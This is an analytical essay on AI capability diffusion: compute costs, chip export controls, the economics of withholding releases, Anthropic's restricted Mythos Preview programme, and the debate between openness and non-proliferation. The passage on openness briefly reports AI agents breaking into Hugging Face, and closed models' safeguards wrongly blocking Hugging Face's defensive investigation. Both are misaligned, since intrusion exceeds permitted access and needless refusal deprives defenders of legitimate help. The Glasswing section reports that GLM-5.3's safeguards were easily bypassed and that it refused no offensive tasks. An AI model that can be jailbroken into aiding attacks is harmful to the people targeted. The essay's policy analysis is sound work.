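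Most of the difference seems to come from scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20x, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

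The study extrapolates these numbers across about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI points out, and the largest model in its experiments had 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Still, the basic finding is plausible, because researchers had already seen some network designs benefit more from scale than others.

The spread of public algorithms depends partly on how much computing power a developer needs to benefit from them. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, it would complete 10¹⁶ operations in 25 seconds. A run of 1.3 × 10²² operations would take about 9,000 chip-hours and cost around $18,000. A company with $1 million to spend is therefore well past the point where these algorithms become useful, and so are some hobbyists, though they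 would benefit less than OpenAI does.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be a better example of a public method that needs scale, since it did little for DeepSeek's smaller models. A small developer can get around this by downloading a strong pretrained model.

Scale also affects who discovers an algorithm. An improvement that looks modest in a small experiment may matter a lot in a large one, so researchers with few chips may never notice it. Once a large developer publishes the result, those researchers no longer need to run the large experiment themselves.

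The pattern might not hold if computing became scarcer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that algorithms may work better at large scale because researchers have been scaling up and choosing the algorithms that work well there. Researchers who could not scale up would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with little computing power.

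### Training, fine-tuning and running

The barrier posed by computing power depends on what someone wants to do. The table gives rough computing costs, assuming the chip price and speed used above where no other figure is available. It excludes salaries and failed attempts.

| Task | Computing cost | Who can probably afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | about $140 million | a few large companies and governments |
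| Pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V3 | about $6 million | well-funded companies |
| Train an existing large model to reason, as DeepSeek did for R1 | about $300,000 | small companies and some university groups |
| Distil reasoning into a model with 32 billion weights, using 100,000 traces | $16,000–26,000 for the traces, plus about $200 per pass over them | small teams and determined individuals |
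| Run one small model at home | under $2,500 for a graphics card | many individuals |
| Run 10,000 long simulated cyberattacks with GLM-5.2 | about $460,000 | companies, governments and organised criminals |

Only the first of these tasks is out of reach for nearly everyone. Releasing a model's weights removes most of the computing barrier, because others can then skip pretraining.

Running many copies is different, because the cost grows with the amount of work. An attacker with one graphics card and a state with a data centre might have the same model, but the state could use it against thousands of targets at once. Large companies have the same advantage in defence. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion that year.

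This barrier is also getting lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, running the 10,000 simulated attacks in the table a year later would cost between $46,000 and $92,000.

The barrier to running a single copy of a model is already low. Epoch AI found that top gaming graphics cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

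Laptops show the same trend. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best open-weight model it could run scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in 2024 and 47 in 2026, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June 2026. The article calls the rise from 10 to 47 a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence, but ratios of benchmark scores don't measure ratios of intelligence. The laptop also ran a heavily compressed version of the later model, and compression usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

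Training at home is much further off. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments probably could not control AI by monitoring computing power if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If training costs kept falling 4.2-fold a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $2,500, roughly the price of such a card, in about seven years. At 8.4-fold a year, it would take about five. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long.

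### Chip export controls

The United States has tried to limit China's access to computing power. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country, and it added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a broader framework from January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers and, for the first time, put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The government rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

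U.S. chip export controls have made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek still built V3 and R1, using H800 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Chinese developers have since released a series of strong open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

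These releases don't rule out that the controls had an effect, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with more chips. DeepSeek thought that further progress might require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need computing power. The best Chinese models also remain much less capable than the leading closed models. Controls that held Chinese companies back mainly at the frontier would produce such a gap, but differences in data, staff and secret methods could also explain it.

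Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips have not closed the gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre using Ascend chips had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in the United States.

The controls also have gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that they assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide no means to do any of this, so nobody can learn from them how much Chinese developers rely on smuggled or rented chips. Some developers certainly have access to chips more powerful than the H800, since Tang and colleagues, mostly from Renmin University and Ant Group, trained their trillion-weight reasoning model on 320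 of Nvidia's H200s.

Rented chips may be the easier gap to close, because a cloud company knows its customers and can cut them off. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly because of lost access to rented chips. Losing that access would delay the next leading Chinese model much more than it would hinder people who adapt existing ones. One pass of training over 100,000 reasoning traces takes eight chips about 13 hours, and inspectors would have little chance of spotting such a small job.

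## What does withholding a technique gain, and what does it cost?

Export controls limit what other people can do with a technique. The developer that has it first can also withhold it by keeping the method secret or restricting who may use the model. A developer can release a withheld technique later, but it can't take back one it has already released.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in 1974, using the example of land that could be preserved or developed. If the land stays wild, someone can still build on it later, but nobody can undo the building. Arrow and Fisher showed that an owner who expects to learn more has a reason to delay, even if building looks slightly better on average today. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

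Suppose a company thinks a release has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30. Waiting a few months would reveal which is true, but would cut the benefit from 10 to 9:

```
release now:                      0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
wait, then release only if safe:  0.8 × 9  + 0.2 × 0  = 7.2
```

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting is worth 5.2 more if the company learns something in the meantime. If it learned nothing and released anyway, the average result would be 1.2, worse than releasing at once. Imperfect tests can still justify the wait. If they caught only half of the harmful cases and never mistook a safe release for a harmful one, waiting would be worth 4.2.

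The case for waiting also depends on the release being permanent. If the company could withdraw a harmful release after damage of only 1, releasing now would be worth 7.8, and it would have no reason to wait. A company that hosts its model is closer to this position because it can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Waiting is worth less if a rival may release something equivalent in the meantime. Suppose that would leave an average result of 1, because the world would face the same risk and the company would have lost its head start. If *r* is the chance of this happening, waiting pays when:

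```
(1 − r) × 7.2 + r × 1 > 2,   so   r < 5.2 / 6.2, or about 84%
```

A company should therefore wait unless it is nearly certain that someone will overtake it. But that risk grows quickly with the number of rivals. If each of five rivals has an independent 30% chance of releasing before the company does, the chance that at least one will is 83%, and waiting is only slightly better than releasing now. With six rivals, the chance is 88%, and releasing now is better.

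These figures include harm to everyone. A company that counted only its own profits might leave out most of the 30 in harm, because other people would suffer it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful rival can release something harmful. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, so the group acts too often even if all its members mean well.

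If ten developers could each release the same harmful technique, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one would release it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming they make their mistakes independently. The chance is lower if they rely on the same tests, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that members of such a group share their evidence before acting, and sometimes defer to the others even when they disagree. A developer that thinks a release is safe should ask why nine others with the same technique have held back. This is hard for competitors to do, especially across borders. The opposite problem arises when any one member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

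### What the time is for

Waiting also gives other people time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the period before widely available models catch up with the leading ones an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A later release lengthens the buffer, and so does a better forecast, because it lets defenders start earlier.

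Toner suggests preparing for hacking by, among other things, helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion. It argues that limiting diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

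Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the defence. Recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, which is ample time for a single software fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw found by its model Claude Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Researchers customarily disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, which is also within the buffer.

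Biological defences take longer. Scientists have been trying for decades to make a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples. Even a rule can take years to establish and then lose its backing. Toner points to the DNA screening rules in President Biden's AI executive order of October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always work. The buffer could be too short, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes the models people already have much better at hacking, leaving defenders little or no warning.

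### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested the idea in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. At the launch, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It later said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

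The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in June the company admitted about 150 more organisations to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare.

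Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 potential flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

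The backlog of unfixed findings kept growing. By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings of all severities and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

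VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this a "staggering failure", but the record of fixes seems incomplete. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed. The record also leaves out what partners fixed in their own products. Restricted access seems to have helped organisations with staff to repair their own code much more than it helped volunteers.

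VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or people may have fixed them in time.

The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

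Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic and were evaluating a competitor's model, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

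Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model with selected security partners. Patching one serious flaw takes about that long on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

By autumn, defenders were working much faster but had much more to do. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert notes reports of strained emergency security teams, but thinks this looks like the system working. Nobody can measure how much worse the autumn would have been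 if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### When does publication help attackers more?

Software security researchers normally publish a flaw once people have had time to fix it. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers can't assume the same practice will work for them. They said the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can turn it into a solution that spreads widely.

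A software flaw often does well on these tests because attackers may already know about it, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. A better method of imitating voices does worse. When Microsoft released VibeVoice, it could not also release a patch to protect listeners from being deceived by imitated voices.

A developer can sometimes publish the part that helps defenders and withhold the rest. For example, OpenAI published the results of its worst-case tests of gpt-oss but not the detailed methods.

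AI is also making the balance less favourable for software. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation that could turn a new patch into a working attack without human involvement. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then at risk.

Keeping a security flaw secret for longer has also become less reliable. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a bug that a different researcher then found independently. They plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Secrecy does little to help defenders if an attacker with similar tools is likely to find the same flaw.

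### The case for openness

Outsiders can examine a released model in ways they cannot examine a hosted one. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of 21 models to show how easily people could remove the models' refusals. Liu and colleagues found the length bias in widely used training software because they could read the code. If nobody but the developers had been able to check, the mistakes might have lasted longer, and the developers would have had a reason not to publish them.

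Openness can help defenders in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use leading closed models to investigate. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

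Restricted access also lets a few companies decide who gets protection. By June, Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to Project Glasswing, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. Z.ai made the same point to support its own case. Baptista and Chen report that it wanted advanced defensive tools available to open-source developers and smaller security teams.

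Governments can use the same control. The American order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 cut off users around the world without warning. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the suspension raised concerns about the reliability of American AI and gave Chinese rivals an opportunity. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which is an advantage for a business that depends on one.

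Defenders of openness also argue that developers should judge a release by the risk it adds, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess this marginal risk. An analyst first describes a specific threat, then asks how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst next asks how much risk an open model adds and how easily people could defend against the added risk, then states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not answered enough of these questions to show that open models added risk.

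By this standard, even Mythos may have added less than its results suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers without such a model could already find many of the flaws that Mythos found. Aisle, a security company with a product to sell, claimed that its own system did better in several tests.

Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can miss a gradual increase, because every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten releases each add 5% to the risk that existed just before them. Each looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. A developer can catch the increase by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available several years earlier.

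### The case for non-proliferation

The argument for preventing the spread of dangerous models is that some people would want to misuse them, and one person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A model might, for example, help almost anyone release a new pathogen. Nobody could recall the model afterwards, and developing a better defence might take years.

A harm this large can outweigh years of useful applications even if it is unlikely. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of harm is only 1%, but the harm is 3,000 instead of 30. Releasing now would then have an average result of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 3,000, or about −20. One company's restraint would achieve little if others released the same thing, which is a reason for governments to set limits that apply to everyone.

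Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made this case in 2025. In Toner's summary, they proposed three ways to keep AI that could be catastrophically misused away from malicious actors. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make hosted models less likely to help with attacks.

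Toner accepts most of the reasoning about misuse but thinks indefinite non-proliferation would fail, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

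Even without this problem, nuclear controls have required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out. They were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips play a similar role for training the largest AI models, but not for running a small model that someone has already downloaded.

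A supporter of non-proliferation could answer that a delay of a few years would still save lives if defenders used the time well. Toner largely agrees and supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous ability. She suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two. The main disagreement, then, is how long governments should try to hold an ability back and how much surveillance they should accept to do it.

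The benefit of withholding a technique may differ between fields. Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers, so a delay of months can help a great deal. In biology, the same delay would give much less protection. This strengthens the case for a long restriction but also makes it harder to say when the restriction could end.

### How well do companies keep their secrets?

Leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they used to. The developers of all nine language models in Cottier's study had published details of their training. In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data, computing power and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some of its strategic papers about generative AI.

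Cottier expected this in 2022, when he was 70% confident that the top three developers would be more closed in every later year than they were then. He also expected other groups to respond by publishing more, which DeepSeek and others have since done. Publishing makes companies' results more credible and helps them recruit researchers who want recognition for their work.

Withholding only the details may gain little. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's settings would save someone copying it about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. Published training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks. Such secrecy mostly slows less experienced teams, while a company's strongest competitors can work out the details themselves.

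Employees and hackers have also taken secrets that companies tried to keep. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions.

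Even short-term secrets can leak when several organisations have to share them. In autumn 2026, the security firm Calif found two serious software flaws that leaked before their planned announcements, according to Hackaday. The second was in Java, which runs on a huge number of servers. Calif went public early, and the developers released fixes that afternoon.

Known leaks are a poor guide to how well secrecy works, because outsiders don't hear about the secrets companies keep. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in how efficiently developers used computing power, which suggests that some useful methods stay inside one company for a while. But competitors may not need a leak to catch up, as DeepSeek showed with R1.
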